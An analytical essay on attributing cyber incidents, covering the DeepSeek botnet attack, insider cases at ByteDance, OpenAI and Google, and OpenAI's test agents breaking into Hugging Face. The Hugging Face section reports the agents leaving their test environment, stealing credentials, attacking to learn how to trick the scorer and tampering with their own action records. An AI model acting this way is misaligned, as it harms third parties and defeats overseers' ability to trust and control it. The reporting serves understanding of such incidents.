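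XLab also noted that the attack peaked between 3 and 4 a.m. in Beijing, which is 2 to 3 p.m. on the American east coast. It took this as a sign that the attack crossed borders and thought the target might have been DeepSeek's service abroad. The timing doesn't identify the attacker, because it was also early evening in London, and an attack can be automated to start at any time.

NSFOCUS relied on the attackers' behaviour as well as their addresses. It recorded two floods against DeepSeek's chat service and three against its API. The chat service was hit on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and again on 25 January. After DeepSeek moved its services to a new IP address on 28 January, the attackers resumed within about 13 hours. NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team had probably planned the campaign.

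The timing suggests that the attackers were paying attention to DeepSeek, but so was much of the technology industry that week. Redirecting the attack to the company's new IP address took little skill, because any domain name server would have supplied the address. Even if the attackers were professionals, that would not show that they worked for a government.

### Two botnets for hire

The best lead came on 30 January, when XLab saw two botnets join the attack at about one and two in the morning. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) identifies them as HailBot and RapperBot. Both were variants of Mirai, malware that mainly infects routers, cameras and similar devices. XLab counted 16 control servers and said the number of attack commands had risen more than a hundredfold since 28 January.

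XLab described the botnets as professional services that "take orders" and said the hackers had clearly bought an attack from them. Each botnet typically attacked more than 100 targets a day across several countries. RapperBot's targets were in countries including Brazil, Russia, China and Sweden, and HailBot's were in countries including China, the United States and Britain. Since the botnets attacked so many targets, their owners could have attacked DeepSeek without having any interest in Chinese AI.

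Another Chinese security company, Antiy, examined the malware itself. Its chairman, Xiao Xinguang, told Huanqiu, the *Global Times*'s Chinese-language website, that the people behind RapperBot seemed to be criminals with an American cultural background. He thought HailBot's makers were hostile to China because its files contained text he took as a deliberate smear. According to Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek*, early samples displayed the words "hail china mainland", and later samples had different text.

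The slogan is very weak evidence. A Chinese patriot could have written it sincerely, someone else could have written it to frame one, or a programmer could have written it as a joke. Even a correct guess about the author would not identify the customer. Mirai's history is also weak evidence. Xiao said that its three original authors were American, but also that its source code had been public since 2016, which made it hard to trace the groups behind its variants.

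Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) relies on XLab's finding that the botnets attacked DeepSeek and does not independently confirm it. The paper examines samples of the two malware families from Antiy's own library.

### The man behind Rapper Bot

On 6 August 2025 US agents searched the home of Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old in Oregon, and took control of Rapper Bot. He was not hard to trace once they had a control server. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the server's Arizona hosting company took payment through PayPal, whose records led to Foltz's Gmail account. Google's records showed that he constantly searched for news about Rapper Bot. Foltz admitted building and running it and said he split the profits with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings".

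The charges became public on 19 August. The US Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* describes a botnet of roughly 65,000 to 95,000 hijacked devices, mainly video recorders and routers. Paying customers sent commands to the devices. Between April and August 2025, the botnet carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims.

Some reports list DeepSeek among those victims. Slashdot's *Oregon Man Accused of Operating One of Most Powerful Attack 'Botnets'* does so in its own introduction, before quoting a *Wall Street Journal* article about the charges. But neither the Justice Department's announcement nor KrebsOnSecurity's detailed account of the complaint mentions DeepSeek. The published link between RapperBot and the DeepSeek attack still depends on XLab, which identified the botnet months before Foltz was publicly named. XLab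 may well be right, since it monitored the botnet's commands, but the American case does not confirm its finding.

The figures in the complaint could not confirm it either, because the surviving attack data starts in April 2025, more than two months after the attack on DeepSeek. Foltz wiped the botnet's user and attack logs about once a week, so the record of who ordered that attack may no longer exist.

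The arrest bears on the claim that the attack was American. If XLab is right, an American ran one of the botnets, and Xiao's guess about its background was good. But the person who runs a botnet doesn't necessarily choose its targets. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Rapper Bot’ hit the Pentagon in at least 3 cyberattacks* said that the targeting depended on the customer and was sometimes random. The botnet had also hit US Defense Department addresses at least three times. It would be odd for the US government to sponsor a service that attacked its own military, although an American agency could in principle have placed a single order through an intermediary, as any other customer could.

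The botnet's other victims suggest that the attack may not have been political. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the botnet's most frequent and lucrative customers extorted money from online businesses, including many gambling operations based in China. More of its known victims were in China than in any other country. An attack on a suddenly famous Chinese company would have fitted this pattern, although there is no public report that DeepSeek received a ransom demand. A competitor or someone seeking attention could also have paid for the attack.

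Rapper Bot may also have caused the outage on Musk's social network X on 10 March 2025. XLab said the botnet used against X belonged to the same group as those that had attacked DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*. A pro-Palestinian group called Dark Storm Team had claimed the attack on X (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dark Storm Team could have been a customer of the botnet's operators, or it could have claimed somebody else's work. US officials would not tell DefenseScoop whether Rapper Bot was responsible. If it was, the same botnet hit a Chinese AI developer and an American social network within six weeks, and inferring its sponsor from the victim would have given opposing answers for the two attacks.

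Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reported that Foltz signed an agreement on 21 August 2026 to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted using the botnet for himself and for paying customers. At the time of the report, he had not yet entered the plea and the court had not set a sentencing date. He faces up to ten years in prison. The published terms do not mention DeepSeek. His case concerns Rapper Bot, so identifying all of that botnet's customers would still leave HailBot's part unexplained.

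Anyone could rent the botnets, so the addresses of their devices are almost no help in identifying who ordered the attack. DeepSeek's logs would have looked the same whether the customer was a government or an extortionist. The customer is still unknown, and the public evidence neither shows nor rules out state involvement. Payment records or private messages might still identify the customer. Foltz gave investigators the logs of his Telegram chats with Slaykings, but nothing published from them mentions DeepSeek.

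## Hugging Face, 2026: an intrusion by another company's AI agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent system had broken in that month. It did not say who was behind the intrusion because it did not know. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently without anyone intending it.

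The public learned who was responsible eight days after the intrusion ended, much sooner than in the Olympic Destroyer or ChatGPT cases. But the responsible company disclosed this itself, after discovering its part largely by chance.

### Two companies and one intrusion

The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

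| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 July | The agents had not yet got in | Agents were working from a server outside the company, and staff had not noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside the production systems until the company stopped them | Staff still had not noticed |
| 16 July | The company disclosed the intrusion without naming a culprit | |
| 17 July | | As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI asked whether the intrusion had affected its data |
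| 19 July | | An alert led staff to agents in a hacking test, but they saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The company said it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI asked about | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored |
| 21 July | | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

Some accounts start the intrusion on 9 July and others on 11 July. Both are right, because the agents first took over a server elsewhere and worked from it for about two days before they got into Hugging Face. The company later recovered logs from that server, so the timeline it published on 27 July includes the agents' actions there. It covers about 17,600 actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the intrusion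 to 11–13 July in a Reuters interview, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. According to the same Hugging Face timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's own systems.

Accounts also differ by a day on when OpenAI first made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the date as 16 July. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. On either date, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and did not know that it was responsible.

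### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's log of the intruder's actions held more than 17,000 events, spread over many short-lived computing environments and occurring faster than any human team could have produced them. This was good evidence that software was choosing and carrying out the steps. Hugging Face used AI models to read the log. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what it said would normally take days.

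An investigator who traced the attack traffic to its source would have found another victim, because the agents had launched the intrusion from software that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Press reports at first said that the agent had accessed Modal's systems, and Hugging Face had to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself.

The agents also controlled the operation through ordinary public web services, such as text-sharing sites. In a July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, with credentials that the owners had accidentally exposed online. They used one of these accounts for storage. In the Rapper Bot case, investigators found Ethan Foltz through a hosting company's payment records. The records for these four accounts would have identified the wrong people, because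 the accounts belonged to strangers.

The agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. They also downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code. A thief might sell source code, but test answers are of little use to anyone except a person or program taking the test.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets". It did not say then that these were related to tests, and it has not said when it noticed the connection.

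None of this could show whether a person had given an order. The agents worked through a weekend, kept no office hours that could be matched to a time zone, and used no online persona like the "cpyy" that led CrowdStrike to a Chinese army building. Hugging Face could identify the kind of attacker with some confidence, but its evidence was far from enough to identify a sponsor.

### What the first disclosure said

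Hugging Face was mostly careful about attribution. It said the intrusion had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but named no country, group or motive. It also said it did not know which model the agents ran on. It had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face did guess that the software was based on a tool for security research. That was close, since the agents were taking a security test. It was less accurate about the model, suggesting that the intruder might have used a commercial model after bypassing its safeguards, or an open model with no restrictions. Both suggestions assume that an attacker had chosen a model and directed it at Hugging Face. The company did not mention the possibility that a developer's own model had escaped during a test.

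Hugging Face's wording encouraged the same assumption. It wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and said the incident matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. It also said it had separated real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests an intruder trying to mislead investigators. It later reported that most of the 17,600 actions had failed. Some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts, though Hugging Face has not said so.

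Other publications repeated the assumption that a person was behind the intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* discussed which kind of model "the attackers" had relied on. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also referred to attackers. The notice is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI identified itself. These writers had no reason to think otherwise, because every well-known intrusion before this one had a person behind it.

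### How the evidence came together

OpenAI found its agents because they were still active six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. On 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert when agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported that this activity played no part in the chain of events that led to the intrusion. Staff traced the alert to the hacking test and began to shut the test down, still unaware of any connection to Hugging Face.

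On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files from the outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It added that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

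The matching credentials alone would not have proved that there was only one intruder, because two intruders can steal the same password. Turla's habit of working inside other groups' operations shows how easily two campaigns can share traces. In its report, OpenAI said only that the credentials made a single incident "possible". The storage account and the server name made it much more likely, because each company had found them separately. Investigators then had logs from both companies.

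Hugging Face therefore already had a trace of OpenAI in its evidence. It has not said when it found the server name or how it interpreted it. The name could have meant that the intruder was working from OpenAI or that OpenAI was another victim, and both were true. If Hugging Face had already found the name by 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it, a longer conversation between the two security teams might have settled the question three days earlier.

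OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June its monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test. Staff linked the activity to the agents, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. It conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". When Hugging Face published its disclosure, anyone at OpenAI who remembered these episodes had good reason to check the company's own logs.

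Two of Reuters' sources gave a slightly different account. They said OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, but Reuters could not establish what had made the staff look. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had several inaccuracies but would not identify them. OpenAI's account of the alert is more specific, though the company was describing its own failure.

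### A motive that changed

Both companies at first described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat, saying the agents had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and had broken in to steal them. The companies' inference was reasonable, since the agents did read datasets connected with the test.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, came to a different conclusion after studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that the agents could already produce an answer to any task in the test, but had no way to make the automatic scorer accept the answers as properly obtained. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. About 1,200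 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its own systems, because the datasets look the same whether an intruder reads them for answers or for information about the scorer. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. METR and Redwood did not report any attempt to blame somebody else, so this was concealment, not a false flag, but it could still have misled an investigator who trusted those records.

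### If OpenAI had not come forward

No published account shows that Hugging Face or the FBI suspected a foreign state, and nobody acted against one. But OpenAI could easily have stayed silent, because it might never have known about the intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July would not have occurred.

Investigators would probably have kept looking for human attackers, as the press was already doing. Some of the evidence would have suggested skilled ones, because the intruder had exploited previously unknown flaws and reached an internal network and private source code. It had also taken database passwords and cloud keys, which criminals could sell or use for extortion, so criminals would have remained plausible suspects. But no published account mentions a ransom demand or an attempted sale, and an analyst could have read that absence,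 together with the intruder's skill, as a sign of an intelligence service.

An analyst could also have taken some of the evidence for pre-positioning. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, noticed that whenever the agent gave a cloud service a destructive command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. He took this as a sign that the agent was not trying to break anything, but a saboteur who wanted to know what he could destroy later might do the same. The agents had also altered a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The change never reached Hugging Face's products, but after SolarWinds an investigator would have had to consider that the intruder meant it to.

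The evidence for blaming any particular state would have been much weaker. Nothing either company has published points to a foreign country. The use of an open model would have been poor evidence against China, since anyone can download one, and Hugging Face was itself using a Chinese one to investigate. Suspicion might still have fallen on China, because Hugging Face had raised the possibility of an open model and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the intrusion. "This would be an international crisis", he wrote. That is his opinion of how governments would react, and his example assumes a correct attribution. A mistaken attribution to China could presumably have provoked a similar reaction, at least until someone corrected it.

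Other evidence would have worked against such a mistake. The agents launched the intrusion from a server running an application for CyberGym, and the five datasets concerned the same family of tests. An intelligence service with this much access to Hugging Face would have had more valuable things to look for. Above all, Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server. Somebody would probably have asked OpenAI about it eventually, and OpenAI would have had to search its logs. Silence would therefore most likely have left the culprit unknown for longer, with some speculation about state involvement.

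Investigators could also have identified the right company but misunderstood what it had done. Suppose they had traced the intrusion to OpenAI without seeing its internal records. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed, Hugging Face is a leading promoter of open ones, and the intruder had taken Hugging Face's source code. Investigators could reasonably have suspected deliberate industrial espionage. They would have been wrong about OpenAI's intent, and OpenAI held the evidence that could have corrected them.

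### Months instead of days

Other cases in 2026 took much longer to discover. After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. In Australia, an AI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not receive a report until September.

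If either developer's victims had noticed an intruder during those months, they would have had to identify it without the developer's help. Hugging Face may have been better placed than most to notice an intruder. IST pointed out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI in its defences, and that similar intrusions at organisations with weaker defences could have done more damage.

### Whether "the AI did it" is an attribution

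OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible, but OpenAI and news reports described what they did differently. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the models "circumvented controls" and compromised Hugging Face's systems. News reports used stronger language. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) wrote that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue", though the public statement does not use that phrase.

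Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to treating the agent as an independent actor, telling The Korea Times that this deflects some criticism from the company. He said people at OpenAI had decided to switch off certain safeguards, and the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, put more weight on the agents' autonomy. As far as he could tell, they had carried out the hack by themselves, and it was the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a cyber operation.

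Shea-Blymyer and Cools were mostly addressing different questions. Shea-Blymyer was explaining who chose the target and the steps, which on the published evidence was the agents. Cools was asking who should be held responsible for the intrusion. "The AI did it" identifies the software that carried out the intrusion, much as an internet address identifies a machine, but it does not replace an attribution to an organisation. "OpenAI's agents did it" is more complete, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and reduced the safeguards.

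Cools's claim that the agents had simply followed instructions is less well supported. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders cannot check what the instructions were. The test did call for hacking, but METR and Redwood later found that the agents had tried to hide their methods from the scorer, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

A developer that had deliberately broken into a competitor could claim that its agent had escaped, just as a government accused of hacking can claim that someone framed it. To test that claim, investigators would need the prompts, the safeguard settings and the agents' written reasoning, all of which the developer would hold. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood many unedited records, which support its account that nobody ordered the intrusion. But OpenAI had requested the review and confined it to the week from 7 to 13 July. According to IST, METR said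 explicitly that it was answering specific questions, not fully investigating the causes.

It is also unclear how the law applies to an intruder that no person sent. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment by a graduate student, Robert Morris, that spread out of control across the early internet and led to his conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Morris released his program onto the internet on purpose, even if he did not expect so much damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The provisions Schneier seems to have in mind mostly concern intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

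Carelessness would be easier to argue, because staff had seen agents misbehave in June and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation into the incident. A group of state attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its records.

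## ByteDance, 2024, and OpenAI, 2026: insiders and the question of who they worked for

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, over an audio recorder hidden in a conference room that its executives used. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have described his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia, and in November they said they knew of no evidence that he had. Two years earlier ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and trains AI models, accused an intern of sabotaging model training because of a grievance. It did not claim that any foreign government was involved.

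Unlike Hugging Face, which could not identify its intruder, OpenAI had a name within days. But two months later, nobody had established whether Alfozan was acting for anyone else.

### Why a name settles so little

An employee's access is legitimate, so once investigators know whose account did something, they still have to work out whom he was working for. He may be a fake applicant or under pressure from a state or competitor, but he may also be angry with his employer, or collecting material for his next job or his own company. His motives can also change. Someone who takes documents to start a business may later offer them to a state.

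Payments, instructions and deliveries are much better evidence of allegiance than access records. Prosecutors had several of these against Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) quotes the Justice Department's summary of the evidence. A Saudi official met Abouammo in London and gave him a watch that he later valued at $42,000. Abouammo then began looking up private information about Twitter users, including a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. The official twice sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and after the second payment Abouammo asked whether the official wanted more information. This sequence tied a particular official to particular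 searches, although the gift alone might have had an innocent explanation.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance alleges that in June and July 2024 an intern wrote and altered code to disrupt model training in a research project. It says he was unhappy with how his team divided computing resources. The company dismissed him in August and later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

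The case became public in October 2024 through online rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost over $10 million. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. The damages it sought are far below the rumoured loss, which fits the denial, although companies sometimes sue for less than they lost.

The exaggeration could have affected attribution as well as ByteDance's reputation. Someone who believes that an attacker disrupted 8,000 processors will probably look for a powerful enemy, but a few spoiled research runs could easily have been caused by a resentful colleague or an accident.

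Altered training code can make a run crash, learn badly or give results that nobody can reproduce. Programming mistakes, faulty processors and bad data routinely cause the same problems. If engineers find a deliberate change, the code's history may show which account made it. But the change would look the same whether the account's owner had a grievance, a foreign intelligence service had recruited him, or an outsider had stolen his password. Evidence of a grievance has to come from elsewhere, such as colleagues who remember an argument or messages in which he complained.

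If ByteDance had found the altered code but never identified the intern, people outside the company would have had even less evidence of who was responsible. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced AI chips at the time, so a Chinese official who heard of sabotage at a leading Chinese developer would have had an obvious foreign suspect. Nobody is known to have drawn that conclusion, but the same reasoning led American officials to think of Iraq during Solar Sunrise, and sabotaged training is more alarming than a copied password file.

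A grievance does not rule out a foreign role, because intelligence services look for unhappy employees to recruit. That is a reason to check an insider's contacts and finances, but without evidence from those checks, any suspicion of a foreign role would only be a guess.

### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found the recorder wrapped in a wad of toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no security camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that he was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there.

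Prosecutors say that on 5 October a camera recorded him going into the room and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag left elsewhere in the building. The bag also held Alfozan's wallet and identification.

A smaller attribution problem was who had asked a chatbot how to build a continuous audio recorder, make it respond to speech and encrypt its memory card, because the account belonged to Alfozan's wife. Investigators say it shared several identifiers with his own account. They also allege that he used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners.

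If the footage and the bag are as prosecutors describe them, the evidence about who planted the recorder is strong. But almost all of it comes from the prosecution and OpenAI, and no jury has heard the defence's answer.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said its maker had designed it to evade detection, which could suggest an intelligence service. But Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identifies the hardware as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a circuit board that anyone can buy, and the chatbot questions suggest a builder who was still learning. A state could choose ordinary parts to hide its involvement, so the hardware is weak evidence for either explanation.

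The target is somewhat more informative. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder was in a room where executives discussed research, strategy and dealings with governments. Under Rid and Buchanan's rough rules for inferring motive, an interest in strategy points towards an intelligence agency, but at an AI developer it could equally point towards a competitor, an investor or an engineer planning his next move.

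### What the Saudi contacts establish

Prosecutors set out the Saudi connection on 18 October, in a memorandum arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail until his trial. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes WhatsApp messages he exchanged throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors did not name. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and urged him to join it, writing that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan agreed to go, but only after his OpenAI shares vested. He had received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined the company in July 2025.

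This is good evidence that an influential Saudi wanted to hire him. None of the published messages contains a request for OpenAI's secrets or an instruction to record anyone. Prosecutors say the two men wrote to each other frequently, so it is weak evidence of a link that the last message they mention dates from 5 October, the day he allegedly checked behind the television.

His travel plans are similarly ambiguous. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket with his wife and baby son. He was also about to start two months of parental leave. A spy might leave this way before being discovered, but so might a man who had accepted a job back home.

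Reports differ on who arranged the flights. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Employee Accused Of Secret Recording* (2026) says Alfozan booked the original tickets, while The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the Saudi government did. CBS News reports more narrowly that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and son left the day after his arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his entire bail. The consulate may have been helping a well-connected citizen, or the Saudi government may have wanted to get an agent home. The ticket purchase and the bail offer both came after the arrest, so they are better evidence of what Saudi officials thought of Alfozan by then than of what they had asked him to do before.

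Alfozan had also searched OpenAI's internal systems for information about the company's meetings with Saudi government officials. This comes closer than any other published evidence to connecting the alleged spying with Saudi interests. Someone hoping to work on a Saudi AI project would have had his own reasons to search for this information, but Saudi officials might have valued it too.

Later, prosecutors said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. If so, he had been recording for weeks before anyone put the device behind the television. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, adds that he allegedly had AI-generated transcripts, sorted the files by date and content, and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held pictures of a confidential "strategic partnership"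 document.

He probably meant to use the recordings, since he sorted and transcribed them. But investigators have not publicly shown that he gave them to anybody, and uploading them to Dropbox does not prove that he did. A log showing that someone else opened the files would be far better evidence of a recipient than the way he organised them.

### "No spy story"

On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Tse found a significant risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. Tse was also troubled by the consulate's offer, which he compared to a blank cheque.

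The grand jury's indictment of 27 October charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November his lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Rizk's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that Rizk had no basis for assuming their investigation was complete. District Judge Vince Chhabria also questioned keeping Alfozan in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

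Tse changed his mind at the latest hearing, on 24 November, and granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Alfozan must put up half the bond himself and that three old friends will guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

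A week before the hearing, prosecutors had acknowledged that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are in tension but perhaps not contradictory, because having such material does not by itself prove that he stole it. The government may still bring further charges. As of late November, its case was about eavesdropping, and its theory about Saudi Arabia was unproven.

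Some officials had spoken as if the case were about more than that. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal communications from OpenAI and mentioned a serious threat to national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the arrest to a global race for superintelligence. Neither official named Saudi Arabia as the sponsor in the quoted statements, but a reader could easily infer it.

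Engadget went further than prosecutors in its headline, describing Alfozan as allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government. Prosecutors had written that he was in frequent communication with people affiliated with it. They cited these contacts mainly to show that he might flee, which a court can reasonably worry about when a defendant has powerful contacts abroad, even if he has never spied for them.

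### Google and the Chinese beneficiary

Prosecutors in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, did claim that a foreign government was the beneficiary. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Chhabria, who also presided over this case, threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August.

The two offences overlap, but economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew his conduct would benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was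 setting up his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

This evidence showed who stood to gain commercially. To show that the Chinese government would benefit, prosecutors pointed to Ding's investor presentations, which cited China's national AI policies, and to his application in late 2023 to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer for them and on custom chips.

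The jury accepted this, but Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order, which depends on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to the talent programme months after that period. His application may show what he hoped to do with the technology by then, but it is weak evidence of what he intended while copying the files. A founder looking for money in China also has an ordinary commercial reason to praise the government's plans. The Justice Department's published summary mentions no payment or instruction from a Chinese official, the kind of evidence prosecutors had against Abouammo.

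Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from Chhabria's ruling, but when he sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called the theft itself systematic and brazen. He gave Ding 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

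For almost seven months, the official account, backed by a jury, was that Ding had stolen the secrets for China's government. In January an FBI official had said so outright, and the Justice Department had announced the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The ruling overturned only the conclusion that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state. It did not dispute that he stole the secrets or that his motive was commercial, tied to his business plans in China.

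The ruling doesn't prove that no such link existed. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an intelligence analyst could still think the link likely. Governments also act on less evidence than a criminal conviction requires. In October, two months after the acquittal, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

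### What nationality does and does not show

A person's nationality does not show whom he works for. It can indicate where he has relatives, which languages he speaks and where he might flee, and it may indicate which government could put pressure on him. These are reasons to protect an employee and, after an arrest, to think about bail.

Abouammo, who was born in Egypt and lived in the United States, worked for Saudi Arabia. An investigator who started from his place of birth would have looked at the wrong government. Alfozan has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and has applied for citizenship. That doesn't clear him, but anyone who treats his Saudi passport as evidence against him should also consider the application.

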